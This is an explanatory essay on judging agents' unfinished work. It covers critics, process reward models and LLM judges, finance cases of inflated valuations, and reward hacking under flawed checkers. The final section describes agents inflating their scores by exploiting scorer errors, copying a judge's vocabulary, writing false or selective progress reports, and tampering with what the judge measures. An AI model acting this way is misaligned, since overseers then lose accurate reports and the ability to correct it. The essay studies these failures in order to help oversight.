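One way to train a critic is to wait for each run to end, then train it to predict the final result from every earlier state. These targets come from real outcomes, but they are noisy, because a good week-4 state gets a target of 0 if something unrelated goes wrong in week 11. For the coating, the targets also wouldn't be available until year ten.

Temporal difference learning trains each estimate on the one that follows it. After the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, the critic's estimate changes by a fraction α of the surprise:

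V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

If the critic values the week-4 state at 35 and the week-8 state at 60, and α is 0.1, the week-4 estimate rises to 37.5. When a similar project gets worse between week 4 and week 8, the estimate falls. The estimate settles where the rises and falls balance, which is the martingale property. So projects that have reached only week 8 can improve the estimates for week 4.

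The method still needs real final outcomes. If a critic gave every coating 60 every week, its estimates would never differ from one week to the next, and the rule would leave it unchanged until year ten. Only projects with known outcomes can change the last estimates, and those changes then pass back to earlier estimates one step at a time. Errors in late estimates pass back the same way.

Liu and colleagues measured how a critic's accuracy changes with distance from the outcome. They stopped agents at various points in a text-based household environment and a simulated web shop, sampled several possible next actions, and continued from each action to the end several times. They then checked whether the critic's ranking of the actions matched the results. The critic was less accurate when more steps remained, and for the third of states furthest from the end its accuracy was close to chance.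 It could still predict the overall reward to some extent, but not which action was better. Runs in these environments typically last fewer than thirty steps, whereas the coating project involves several thousand decisions.

The remedy, SCALE, adds a second output that predicts only whether the task will succeed, and weights it by its recent accuracy. To measure this accuracy, SCALE compares the predictor's Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result, with that of a constant guess. If half the runs succeed, always guessing 50% scores 0.25, so a predictor that scores 0.20 has reduced the error by a fifth. SCALE multiplies this fraction by a second measure of how well the forecasts track the results to get the weight, which is zero for a predictor that scores 0.25 or worse. On one test of tool use, a model trained with SCALE succeeded 51.75% of the time, compared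 with 48% without the weighting and 43.25% without the success output.

An overseer of slow projects could use the weighting idea, but it depends on a record computed from resolved projects. Until some projects have known outcomes, the overseer can't compute that record, and the right weight is unknown.

### Training a model on labelled steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of an agent's work. To build one, a developer collects many attempts at a task, splits each into steps, obtains a label for every step, and trains a model to predict the labels. Lightman and colleagues used human labels to train PRMs for mathematics and compared this approach with rewarding only the final answer.

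People who label a proof usually judge whether each step is correct, which differs from its value. A correct line of algebra may not help finish the proof, and a slip that the agent will notice a minute later does little harm. Similarly, a chemist might approve every step of a salt-spray test on a resin that has no chance of surviving ten summers. A PRM trained on those labels would then give the project high scores throughout.

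Labels also take a lot of expert time, so developers often generate them automatically. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* describes how Wang and colleagues did this for mathematics. They ran many continuations from each partial solution and labeled the step with the share that reached the right answer. A PRM trained on such labels estimates value rather than correctness, and it does so without running new continuations. But its estimates also reflect the tendencies of the model that produced the original continuations.

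Agents' work is harder to label than algebra. *RewardFlow* (2026) points out that judging an agent's action requires knowing the agent's surroundings and how the action relates to a later goal. In *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built NimCritic, a critic for robots, from 253,276 recorded episodes totaling more than 800 hours of video. A model first labeled what each action achieved, and people then corrected the timing, though they checked only a sample of the training data.

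NimCritic's scoring rule addresses a weakness of ordinary milestones, which stay credited even if the work is later undone. A robot earns temporary half credit for an unsuccessful grasp and credit for placing a block, but it loses that credit if it later knocks the block down. Under such a rule, the coating's milestone mark would have dropped when the panels peeled, instead of staying at 50. The rule still counts only what the robot has achieved so far and does not account for the chance that it will drop the next block.

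A PRM is also only a model, and an agent trained to score well on it can learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Scores without step labels

Two systems from 2026 score steps without needing step labels. The first, Nikulkov's Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, starts from an ordinary reward model, which takes a complete answer and estimates how highly people would rate it. Developers train this kind of model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The model produces a number after every token (a word or piece of a word), but standard training uses only the last number, and the earlier ones are mostly noise.

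Nikulkov adds two penalties to the training, one for when an intermediate score differs from the final score and one for when it differs from the next score. These are the Monte Carlo and temporal difference targets again, with the model's own final score in place of a real outcome. In one example, an answer lists the Fibonacci numbers but has 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as the answer continues with correct numbers.

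To test the scores, Nikulkov showed models only the first halves of two answers and checked whether they scored the better answer higher. The largest model did so 88.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% under standard training, and was as accurate on complete answers as before. Smaller models gained less in some cases, and one reached only 57.6%.

Finding specific errors proved harder. ProcessBench tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, and reports an F1 score that combines its accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. A separate 8-billion-parameter model, which Nikulkov trained on mathematics with labels only for final answers, scored 44.9, while a 72-billion-parameter PRM trained with step labels scored 78.3. Size explains little of the difference, since a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the larger PRM scored 73.5. Step labels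 don't guarantee a good result, though, since some step-labelled models of similar size scored below 30.

The bigger limitation for an overseer is that the method predicts the reward model's final score rather than the real outcome. In week 8 of the coating project, it would forecast the score the reward model will give the final report. That forecast could be excellent and still contain no information about rust. The intermediate scores also aren't an exact martingale, even as forecasts of the model's own final score. When an intermediate score is high, the final score tends to be higher still, so the intermediate scores don't fully reflect the information in the text so far.

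The second system needs no new training. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare two versions of one language model, from before and after reinforcement learning. If the later version is more likely to take an action than the earlier one, training has presumably favoured that kind of action. Their score, the progress advantage, is

β log[π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)],

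where π* is the trained version, π_ref the earlier one, and β a constant. If training raised the probability of an action from 10% to 30%, the logarithm is 1.10. If training lowered it to 5%, the logarithm is −0.69.

The formula follows from how developers often train these models, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the earlier version. The best policy under this objective multiplies the earlier version's probability of each action by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage. Taking logarithms gives the formula. It is exact only if training has reached the best policy, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge is hardly possible to check for published models.

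Models attempted each task eight times, and the method kept the attempt with the best score. Averaged over four sets of agent tasks, a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 62.1% of tasks this way, compared with 54.7% for an average attempt and 67.5% for a perfect choice among the eight. On two of the four sets, though, the method did no better than a single run in which the model always took its most likely next token.

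Oh and colleagues also tested whether the score could tell successful runs from failed ones in simulated customer service. On airline tasks, the score was better at this than Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge for three of the four models they tried, but on retail tasks the judge was better for three of the four. There were only 50 airline tasks. They also picked the best way of combining token scores for each setting, which makes the main results look somewhat better than they should.

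The progress advantage scores an agent's actions and leaves out luck, so the sum of a project's scores does not measure how well the project is going. Oh and colleagues saw this effect in two small puzzle games. In the game where moves always work as intended, choosing attempts by score found a successful one every time when they had the true earlier version of the model. In the other, where moves go astray a fifth of the time, the method fell far short of perfect selection. If an overseer used it on the coating project, the scores would reflect the agent's decisions but not the peeling.

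### Asking a general model to judge

An overseer can also give a general language model the record of the work and a rubric, and ask for a score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the model writes a number from 1 to some maximum. This method needs no training data, but the scores have no fixed meaning. One model may give a 7 to a project with a 40% chance of success, while another gives a 7 to one with an 80% chance.

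In *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a general model compares two unfinished attempts at the same task and judges which has made more progress. When training requires an absolute number, a separate step builds a scale of milestones from a description of the task and one successful run by an expert. In a household task, finding the cup might count for 0.10, picking it up for 0.25, and carrying it to the sink for 0.40. The general model then places each unfinished attempt on this scale without seeing the expert's run.

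Across seven models and two simulated environments, the judges picked the more advanced attempt 92.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure would be lower on all pairs, because Zhao and colleagues left out nearly tied pairs in the household environment. The judges chose the right milestone 74.7% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for guessing. Training agents on changes in the milestone score as well as the final result raised success rates by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points over training on the final result alone.

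The judge's milestone placements were useful for training even though many were wrong. But as Zhao and colleagues say, the judge assesses what an agent has already achieved, while a value function predicts what it will achieve. Two coatings may both have a finished formula and a passed salt-spray test, and so be placed at the same milestone, even though one contains a resin that sunlight will destroy. An overseer could instead ask the judge for a probability of success, but would then need projects with known outcomes to check whether those given a 60% chance succeed about 60% of the time.

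Xu and colleagues use fixed rules to check individual calculations and citations, without running continuations or estimating eventual success. An overseer can use the results as evidence for a mark, but the checks don't produce one.

### Irreversible actions and unseen outcomes

Most of these methods were developed on mathematics problems and games, where a computer can return to any earlier position and check the answer at the end, but in long projects it often can't do either.

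| Method | Data it needs | If actions cannot be undone | If no outcome has ever been seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | A state that can be restarted, and a way to score the end | Works only in a simulator | Counts successes that only the simulator has produced |
| Temporal difference | Records of many runs, some of them resolved | Works from records | Estimates agree with one another but may all be wrong |
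| PRM with human labels | Work divided into steps, and people able to judge them | Works from records | Reflects what the labellers believe leads to success |
| Temporally coherent reward model | Pairs of answers, or answers marked right or wrong | Works from records | Predicts its own final opinion |
| Progress advantage | Two versions of a model, with their probabilities | Works from records | Reflects whatever the developer rewarded instead |
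| General model with a rubric | A rubric, and for the milestone ladder one successful run | Works from records | Has no successful run from which to build the ladder |

Oh and colleagues give sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that prevent repeated continuations from the same state. Robots have the same problem, since nobody can restore a real kitchen exactly thirty times. For this reason, *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rules out methods for robots that require repeated continuations. Jiang and colleagues assume that at least some states are easy to copy and resume.

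An overseer can sometimes arrange for this in advance. If the laboratory paints sixty panels in week 4 and stores forty of them indoors, the agent can try a second treatment in week 8 without losing the first. An agent that writes to customers can send its draft emails to a stand-in, but the stand-in is a simulator, so its replies may differ from a customer's.

Methods that work from records don't require undoing anything, but records contain only what agents did. If every agent so far has chosen the same resin, the records can't show what another resin would have been worth, and a critic will extrapolate when it estimates that value.

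An unseen outcome is a more serious problem, because every method's definition of success then comes from a simulator, an expert's beliefs, or a reward that the developer chose for being quick to measure. Agreement between the methods is weak evidence that they are right if they all learned from the same salt-spray results.

Older projects can partly fill this gap. The overseer could take twenty coatings whose ten-year results are on file and have the simulator mark each one as it stood in week 8, without seeing the results. If the marks average 60 and only eight of the twenty survived, the simulator may be 20 points too optimistic. With twenty coatings, the standard error is about 11 points, so the difference could still be chance. The old coatings also came from chemists, so the comparability problem remains.

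## How model-based valuations have been inflated in finance

Checking an estimate against old projects can reveal unintentional errors, but it helps less when the person who sets the valuations earns more if they are high. Finance has decades of such cases. Some ended in court or before legislators, so the record includes traders' spreadsheets and recorded phone calls. The record covers only inflation that was discovered, so it is a better guide to how people inflate valuations than to how often they do it.

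### Enron

Most companies book the profit on a twenty-year contract as they earn it. In 1992 the energy company Enron persuaded the US Securities and Exchange Commission to let its gas-trading business record long contracts at their estimated value, and Enron later extended the practice to other businesses. When Enron signed a contract, its staff forecast the profit for each year of the contract, discounted those profits to present value, and booked the total at once.

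Suppose a contract should earn $10 million a year for twenty years. At a discount rate of 8%, it is worth $98 million, and all of that counts as profit in the year of signing. If the staff forecast $12 million a year instead, the profit is $118 million, and years may pass before anyone can prove them wrong. The contract adds little profit after that first year, so a company that wants its profits to grow must sign more contracts the next year or raise its forecasts for the old ones.

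In July 2000 Enron agreed with the video rental chain Blockbuster to deliver films to homes over Enron's network for twenty years. The service never got beyond a trial in about a thousand homes. According to SEC court papers, Enron still booked about $53 million of profit on the venture in the last quarter of 2000 and $58 million in the first quarter of 2001. Blockbuster pulled out in March 2001, and Enron reversed the profit of about $111 million that autumn, shortly before it went bankrupt.

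Enron also sold an interest in the venture to an investment vehicle financed mainly by the Canadian bank CIBC, which made an outside buyer appear to agree with the valuation. The SEC alleged that in deals of this kind Enron had privately promised the bank its money back. With such a promise, the sale price would not be evidence of the asset's value, because the buyer couldn't lose money. CIBC settled without admitting the allegation.

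Enron's dealmakers earned bonuses based on the estimated value of the contracts they signed. The company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, should have challenged the estimates. It earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work.

### Credit Suisse's bond desk

In 2007 a group at the Swiss bank Credit Suisse held a trading book worth about $5.35 billion, mostly positions tied to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. As the American housing market fell, these bonds became hard to sell. Traders were supposed to consult the ABX, an index of similar securities, when they valued them.

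The Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney and FBI Assistant Director-in-Charge Announce Charges* (2012) describes how the group set its marks. Kareem Serageldin, the head of the group, gave a subordinate, David Higgs, a daily or monthly profit target. Higgs passed it to the traders, who chose bond prices that produced it. They raised some prices outright, used gains elsewhere in the book to hide markdowns, and kept other prices at their level on a favourable day. From August to December, the ABX index fell, but the marks that should have followed it barely moved.

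In late November, Serageldin told colleagues that they had to find a way to sell the bonds. They didn't sell, because buyers would have paid far less than the marks and a sale would have forced them to record the hidden loss. Inflating a mark therefore gives traders a reason to avoid the sale that would test it.

The *Final Notice* (2008) from the Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, found that three groups in different locations shared the price testing meant to catch inflated valuations in part of the bank's business. They noticed significant discrepancies in August and September 2007 but accepted the traders' explanations too easily. In October they found that different books valued the same kinds of bonds inconsistently, but they attributed this to the different closing times in London and New York and did not investigate further. In November and December some traders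 kept their prices above market indices even after colleagues asked them to stop.

Credit Suisse announced its annual results on 12 February 2008. A week later it announced a write-down of $2.85 billion, which it later revised to $2.65 billion. A supervisor's detailed review of the book, begun at the end of January, had finally led to the write-down. The regulator fined the bank's UK operations £5.6 million.

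Serageldin's bonus for 2007 was more than $1.7 million, and he was also awarded shares worth $5.2 million, which the bank cancelled after it discovered the scheme. The SEC (2012) alleged that he also wanted a promotion. It cited a recorded call from days after the year-end marks, in which Serageldin and Higgs acknowledged that the prices were too high.

Serageldin, Higgs and one of the traders pleaded guilty, so the scheme's existence isn't in dispute, but its size is less clear. Only about $540 million of the write-down came from this trading book, roughly a tenth of the book's stated value, and the bank attributed the total write-down only partly to deliberate misconduct. When prosecutors announced the charges, they put the concealed losses at more than half a billion dollars. The Justice Department's *Former Credit Suisse Managing Director Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court*, which reports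 Serageldin's 30-month prison sentence, puts them at more than $100 million.

### JPMorgan's "London Whale" desk

In 2012 a London desk at JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The press called the trader behind the huge positions the London Whale. Bad trades caused the loss, but for the first few months the desk also hid part of it through its marks, the values it recorded for its positions. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs how the desk did this, mainly from emails, recorded calls and bank records.

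Dealers quoted a range for each contract, from the price at which they would buy to the price at which they would sell. Accounting rules required the desk to pick the price in that range that best represented fair value. Until early 2012 it usually picked one near the midpoint, but then it began to pick prices closer to whichever end made its losses look smaller.

Four positions from the end of March show the result. Prices are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and a lower price was better for the desk in each case.

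| Position | Dealers' range | Midpoint | Desk's mark | Desk's own trade on 30 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American index, 7-year | 88.00–91.00 | 89.50 | 88.00 | 90.00 |
| North American index, 10-year | 110.75–113.75 | 112.25 | 110.75 | 113.00 |
| European index, 7-year | 123.25–131.25 | 127.25 | 119.75 | 129.00 |
| European index, 10-year | 144.25–151.25 | 147.75 | 144.25 | 149.00 |

Three of the marks are at the bottom of the range, and the fourth is below it. The marks were supposed to reflect the price at which the desk could exit its positions, but all of its own trades that day were on the other side of the midpoint. Small differences in the marks mattered because the positions were huge. The SEC's *Complaint* (2013) against two of the traders quotes an email in which one of them wrote that three basis points in a single position would account for $100 million.

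The bank's Controller, its senior accounting officer, later examined 18 positions that the desk had held throughout the quarter. At the end of January, nine of the marks were on the favourable side of the midpoint, five were on the unfavourable side and four were exactly on it. By the end of March, 17 were on the favourable side and one was on the midpoint. (The Senate report says that all 18 had moved to the edge of the range, but its own figures put one at the midpoint.) If honest errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, all 17 would be favourable about once in 131,000 tries. A single trader's marks are not independent, so the real probability is higher, but seeing the pattern did not require valuing a derivative.

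Julien Grout, a junior trader, entered the marks each day. For five days in March, he also kept a spreadsheet of what the losses would have been at midpoint prices. By 16 March the desk had reported losses of $161 million for the year, compared with $593 million in the spreadsheet. A week later the head trader, Bruno Iksil, estimated losses of about $600 million at midpoints and $300 million even at the most favourable quotes. The desk reported a loss of $12 million for the day.

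Two internal reviews found the gap but approved the marks. The valuation control group, which was responsible for checking the traders' prices but belonged to the same office, conducted the first. It adjusted only the few marks that differed from an independent price by more than a set tolerance. The Controller's special review then found that the desk had reported $512 million less in losses than midpoint prices would have shown. It still called the marks "consistent with industry practices" because most were within the dealers' range, which meant the bank was willing to accept any loss between $719 million and $1.2 billion.

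The tolerance applied to each position separately. That is reasonable for random errors, which largely cancel across a hundred positions. But if someone skews every mark in the same direction, each one can pass while the total is wrong by half a billion dollars.

The trading partners of JPMorgan's London desk had less reason to tolerate inaccurate valuations. The two sides of a derivative exchange collateral based on its current value, so each keeps its own valuation, or mark, and loses money if the other's is wrong. Collateral disputes peaked at $690 million. Morgan Stanley pointed out that its marks agreed with those of JPMorgan's investment bank but differed sharply from the London desk's. In May, JPMorgan made the desk use midpoint prices from the same independent service as the investment bank, and the disputes had nearly disappeared by the end of the month.

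Even then the bank regarded the earlier marks as acceptable. It changed its mind in June, when investigators listened to recorded calls in which the traders disparaged their own marks. In July it cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. The bank said the marks hadn't clearly broken accounting rules, but it had acted because the traders hadn't set them in good faith. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations rejected this reliance on intent and argued that a reviewer needs to check only how far the marks are from the midpoint and whether the deviations consistently help the people who set them. This test is also more practical for an overseer, who can rarely be sure what an agent intended.

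Estimates of the error differ. The control group's figure of $512 million used one set of midpoints. The SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013) records JPMorgan's admission that using the investment bank's prices would have added about $750 million to the quarter's losses. JPMorgan also learned from its reviews that the control group was "woefully ineffective" and too close to the traders. It paid about $920 million in penalties to four regulators.

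The cases against the individual traders never reached a verdict. The SEC alleged that Grout and a manager, Javier Martin-Artajo, inflated the marks to please their superiors and improve their chances of promotion and bonuses. In July 2017, the Justice Department moved to drop the parallel criminal charges because it no longer believed it could rely on Iksil's testimony (Justice Department, 2017). A month later, the court dismissed the SEC's claims and barred it from bringing them again, according to a case record from NYU Law.

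### Infinity Q

An outside pricing service can remove a trader's discretion only if the trader can't change how the service calculates prices. Infinity Q Capital Management, an American firm, ran a mutual fund and a private fund that both held complex swaps, including contracts whose payout depends on how much share prices fluctuate. The firm told investors that an independent service valued these swaps. But the firm's founder and chief investment officer, James Velissaris, had access to the service's settings and altered the inputs and some of the code so that it returned higher values.

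The firm's fees depended on the value and performance of its funds. The SEC alleged that the funds were overvalued by more than $1 billion and that Velissaris took tens of millions of dollars in fees. The auditor and the funds' administrator should have caught the changes, but Velissaris gave the auditor falsified documents about the terms of the swaps. The scheme came out in February 2021 after SEC staff questioned the valuations. The mutual fund, which then reported assets of about $1.7 billion, stopped letting investors withdraw money. Velissaris pleaded guilty to securities fraud and in 2023 was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

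Infinity Q's marks officially came from an independent source using observable market data, but they actually depended on one person's choices. They would belong in rank 3 of the ranking for agents' work. An overseer could similarly mistake an outside laboratory's result for independent evidence by not asking who chose the temperature, salt concentration and number of hours.

### Private credit in 2025 and 2026

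Private credit funds lend directly to companies and usually hold the loans until the borrowers repay. The loans seldom trade, so the fund's manager typically oversees their valuation. The manager also often earns a fee that rises with that valuation. For example, a 1.25% annual fee on $10 billion of loans is $125 million, and overvaluing the loans by 4% would add $5 million.

Renovo Home Partners, an American company that remodelled kitchens and bathrooms, owed about $150 million in private debt, most of it to the asset manager BlackRock. According to Bloomberg's *BlackRock Eyes 100% Loss on Private Loan Amid Debate Over Marks* (2025), BlackRock valued its share at 100 cents on the dollar about a month before it cut the value to zero. In between, Renovo filed for bankruptcy and indicated that it would shut down. According to an explanation quoted by Fintool, a financial data company, the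 collapse was due to problems with Renovo's performance and cash early in the fourth quarter.

It happened again within months, when BlackRock cut its valuation of a roughly $25 million loan from full value to almost nothing (InvestmentNews, *BlackRock's previously disclosed loan writedown adds to private credit jitters*, 2026). The borrower was a company that bought Amazon storefronts.

Neither write-down proves that the earlier mark was dishonest or wrong, because a few loans honestly marked near full value will still fail. As with the fifty coatings, the fair test is to count failures across a whole group, here every loan marked near full value on the same date.

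Several funds often share one loan and value it separately, so their accounts can show different values for it on the same day. Similar disagreements arose between two JPMorgan units and between separate books at Credit Suisse. Such a gap gives an outsider a reason to ask for both calculations before the borrower repays or fails, though it doesn't show which value is better.

The accusations of deliberate inflation remain allegations. Romero (2026), in *Investors sue Blue Owl advisor, allege inflated marks drove windfall fees*, reports that in June 2026 two shareholders sued the firm that manages a technology lending fund for the asset manager Blue Owl, alleging that it inflated asset values to collect $276 million in fees. In October, DiMauro (2026), in *The worry hanging over private credit*, reported investors' allegations that some of the biggest names on Wall Street had inflated their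 valuations. According to DiMauro (2026), in *Private-credit worries spur Fed review*, the US central bank is also looking into how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks value private-credit loans, though its inquiry is not a finding against any of them.

### Private equity marks during fundraising

Researchers can study inflated valuations across hundreds of private equity funds, because they can compare a fund's marks, its estimates of what its holdings are worth, with the cash that investors eventually received. A private equity firm raises a fund, buys companies, and sells them over about ten years. It usually starts raising its next fund after three to five years, when it has sold few of them. Prospective investors therefore have to judge the firm largely by marks it set itself, much as the manufacturer must decide on the coating in week 12.

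*How Fair Are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?* (Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke, 2013) examined 761 funds in which California's public pension fund had invested. Valuations were conservative for most of a fund's life, and investors typically received considerably more than the valuations had implied. The exception was when a firm was raising its next fund: valuations rose during that period and gradually fell back after the new fund closed. The returns firms reported during fundraising were a poor guide to final returns.

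A firm could produce part of this pattern honestly by waiting for a good year before it raises money. *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* (Barber and Yasuda, 2017) found that firms tend to raise money when their current fund ranks near its peak, and that performance eroded afterwards at firms without an established reputation. Some erosion is expected even with honest marks, because a fund's average return since it started falls when ordinary years follow an exceptional one. Markdowns are harder to excuse, because correct marks are a martingale and so shouldn't tend to fall after a date the firm chose.

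In *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* (2019), Brown, Gredil and Kaplan found that some underperforming managers inflated their returns during fundraising, but that these managers were less likely to raise another fund. On average, then, investors do not seem to have been fooled. The best-performing funds appeared to understate their values, perhaps to keep a reserve for a bad year.

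This is reassuring about investors with long experience, many funds to compare and the freedom to refuse, but less so about an overseer with none of these. Investors can discount a suspicious mark because they have seen how earlier funds turned out, while the overseer of fifty unresolved coatings has no such history. Discounting also gives honest managers a reason to start inflating. If investors take 10% off every mark because they expect inflation, they will undervalue an honestly reported fund by 10%.

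### The case for model marks

Because models are so easy to manipulate, market prices could be a better basis for valuation wherever they exist. In 2008, however, banks complained that market prices had themselves become misleading.

Suppose a bond has a 90% chance of paying 100 and a 10% chance of paying 40, so its expected payment is 94. A bank that needs cash immediately, in a market with few buyers, might sell it for 65. If every other bank must then value the same bond at 65, each records a large loss, and some may have to sell bonds to satisfy regulators. Those sales push the price down further. Critics of fair value accounting argued that it could turn a shortage of cash into a wave of bank failures in this way.

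Fair value assumes an orderly sale, so the rules did not require banks to use a forced-sale price. On 30 September 2008, staff of the SEC and the body that sets American accounting standards confirmed that a company could use its own estimates of future cash flows when no active market existed. Congress then ordered the SEC to study the dispute. The SEC's report that December advised against suspending fair value accounting and concluded that the practice did not appear to have played a meaningful role in that year's bank failures.

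Later research gives each side some support. Stanton and Wallace (2011), in *The Bear's Lair*, found that crisis prices for the top-rated part of the ABX, the family of indices that Credit Suisse's traders should have consulted, were inconsistent with any reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults. A bank could therefore have had an honest reason to mark its safest bonds above the index. However, Laux and Leuz (2010), in *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, found little evidence that fair value accounting had driven prices down, and thought it more likely that banks had marked their assets too high.

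A single sale is often not enough to show whether an earlier valuation was too high. In July 2008 the investment bank Merrill Lynch sold a collection of mortgage-related securities for $6.7 billion, about a month after valuing them at $11.1 billion, and it lent the buyer most of the money. Merrill may have sold too cheaply in a panic, or the earlier valuation may have been inflated.

Valuing an asset with a model is easiest to defend when the holder can wait and wants to forecast what the asset will eventually pay. An overseer judging an agent's work is in the same position. If a bankrupt manufacturer sold its half-finished coating for the price of the laboratory equipment, the overseer of a similar coating would learn almost nothing from that price about how well their own coating will prevent rust.

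But anyone who is losing money can also claim that the market is wrong. The head of JPMorgan's internal inquiry told the Senate investigators he was convinced that the London traders believed this and expected their positions to recover. The portfolio went on to lose billions more. A trader who believes the market is mistaken can say so in a report and show the midpoint next to the preferred mark, but the London traders showed their superiors only the preferred mark. Credit Suisse's bankers had less of a defence, since they had admitted to each other that their prices were too high.

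### The recurring methods

People inflated marks in these cases by four main methods, and most of the schemes combined several of them.

**Choosing favourable inputs** inflates a valuation most when it has many inputs. Someone forecasting revenue from a film service might multiply the number of homes it can reach, the share that subscribe, the number of films each subscriber rents and the price per film. Raising each input by 5% may be defensible, but together the four increases raise the forecast by 22%. A reviewer who checks each input separately could approve all four, as JPMorgan's reviewers did with individual marks.

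Changing the method can improve an estimate without any change in the asset. In January 2012, JPMorgan's investment office was breaching a limit on its estimated risk. It hurriedly adopted a new model, which halved the estimate for the London portfolio and ended the breach. The bank later found that the model relied on manual data entry and contained formula errors, and it went back to the old one in May. Running both models on the same day's positions would at least have shown how much of the drop came from the new model.

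**Delaying bad news** leaves a different trace in the marks, which become too smooth. The SEC alleged that Martin-Artajo told a colleague to show losses only when a market event could explain them, but to record gains as they came. The colleague warned that a portfolio of that size should swing by as much as $20 million to $40 million a day, but over several days in March the reported swings were between $122,000 and $1.1 million. Delay also lets anyone who knows about the hidden loss predict how the marks will move, which they could never do with correct marks.

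Traders and companies can **capture the checker** without paying a bribe. In early 2001 Enron complained to its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods. Andersen then took him off Enron matters. According to press accounts of the Credit Suisse case, traders asked friends at other firms for "independent" prices and got the figures they had requested. Inside the bank, according to the Financial Services Authority, influential traders talked down the discrepancies and helped shape the method for testing their own prices. The checkers were often junior, overworked and less familiar with the bonds than the traders, so when a price looked wrong, they asked the traders to explain it.

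## How trained agents inflate their scores

Serageldin and Higgs knew their prices were too high. An agent's scores can become just as inflated without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, even when the score is undeserved.

### How training finds a scoring error

Suppose eight copies of an agent each write a week-4 report on the coating, and the work behind each report deserves a score of 40. One copy happens to include a table of resin properties. The scorer overrates tables, so it gives that report 48 and the others 40. Many developers train on the difference between each attempt's score and the group's average, which here is 41. The report with the table is 7 points above the average and the others are 1 point below, so training makes tables more likely. Eventually all eight reports include a table and score 48. With no differences left between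 the scores, training stops changing the reports, but every score is still 8 points too high.

If the scorer had overrated all eight reports by 8 points from the start, the agent would have learned nothing from the error, because the average would have risen by 8 too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that any constant error leaves the ranking of the attempts unchanged. Such an error can still lead a manufacturer to fund a bad project, but in training an agent learns to exploit only errors that favour some attempts over others.

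The overrated behaviour can be very rare at first. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 17,000 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each, or 272,000 attempts in one pass. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear about 27 times in that pass. Under the exp(A/β) formula behind the progress advantage, if the behaviour scores 8 points more than everything else and β is 1 point, its odds would grow by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. That would raise its frequency from one in 10,000 attempts to nearly one in four, although real training may stop well short of that.

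Scores can become inflated even if nobody has noticed the scorer's weakness. Wahi describes an automated process that revised the written instructions of a system for finding defects, without retraining any model. One revision copied the preferred vocabulary of a model judge, which raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

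Agents can raise their scores without improving their work. They can copy the judge's vocabulary, or write progress reports that are false or that are true but leave out the bad news. An agent with enough access can also interfere with whatever the judge measures.

### An experiment with an exact checker

An overseer who sees a score rise during training usually can't tell how much of the rise is real, because nobody can compute the true value of every attempt. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute it. A set of rules allows or blocks an agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The model states the decision and cites the features that determined it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out the correct reasons for every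 decision.

A correct reason is a set of features that settles the decision regardless of the other features, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that property. The exact checker calculates precision P, the share of cited features that belong to a correct reason, and recall R, the share of a correct reason that the model cited. The score is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. If three features are the only correct reason and the model cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it also cites five others, P is 3/8, R is 1, and the score is 0.55.

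Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged the checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. They also scored every attempt with the exact checker, but did not use those scores in training. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731 on 96 test cases with rules it had not seen. The table gives the true score after training, with two figures where there were two runs.

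| Checker used in training | Its fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature with a fixed probability | 0.821 at 5%; 0.678, 0.648 at 15%; 0.641 at 30% |
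| Coarse | Cannot tell certain similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Out of date | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | Uses a model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency checker produced the clearest case of inflation. By the end of the first run, its score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite extra features, which can never make a sufficient set insufficient. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations did not get longer, so a limit on length would not have stopped this.

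With the outcome-only checker, the model learned almost nothing. It nearly always got the decision right, so every attempt in a group got the same full score, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. An overseer watching only the checker's score would have seen a perfect 1.000, while the true score drifted slightly below its starting point. In a later repeat, one outcome-only run ended as far below the exact-checker run as the padded runs did.

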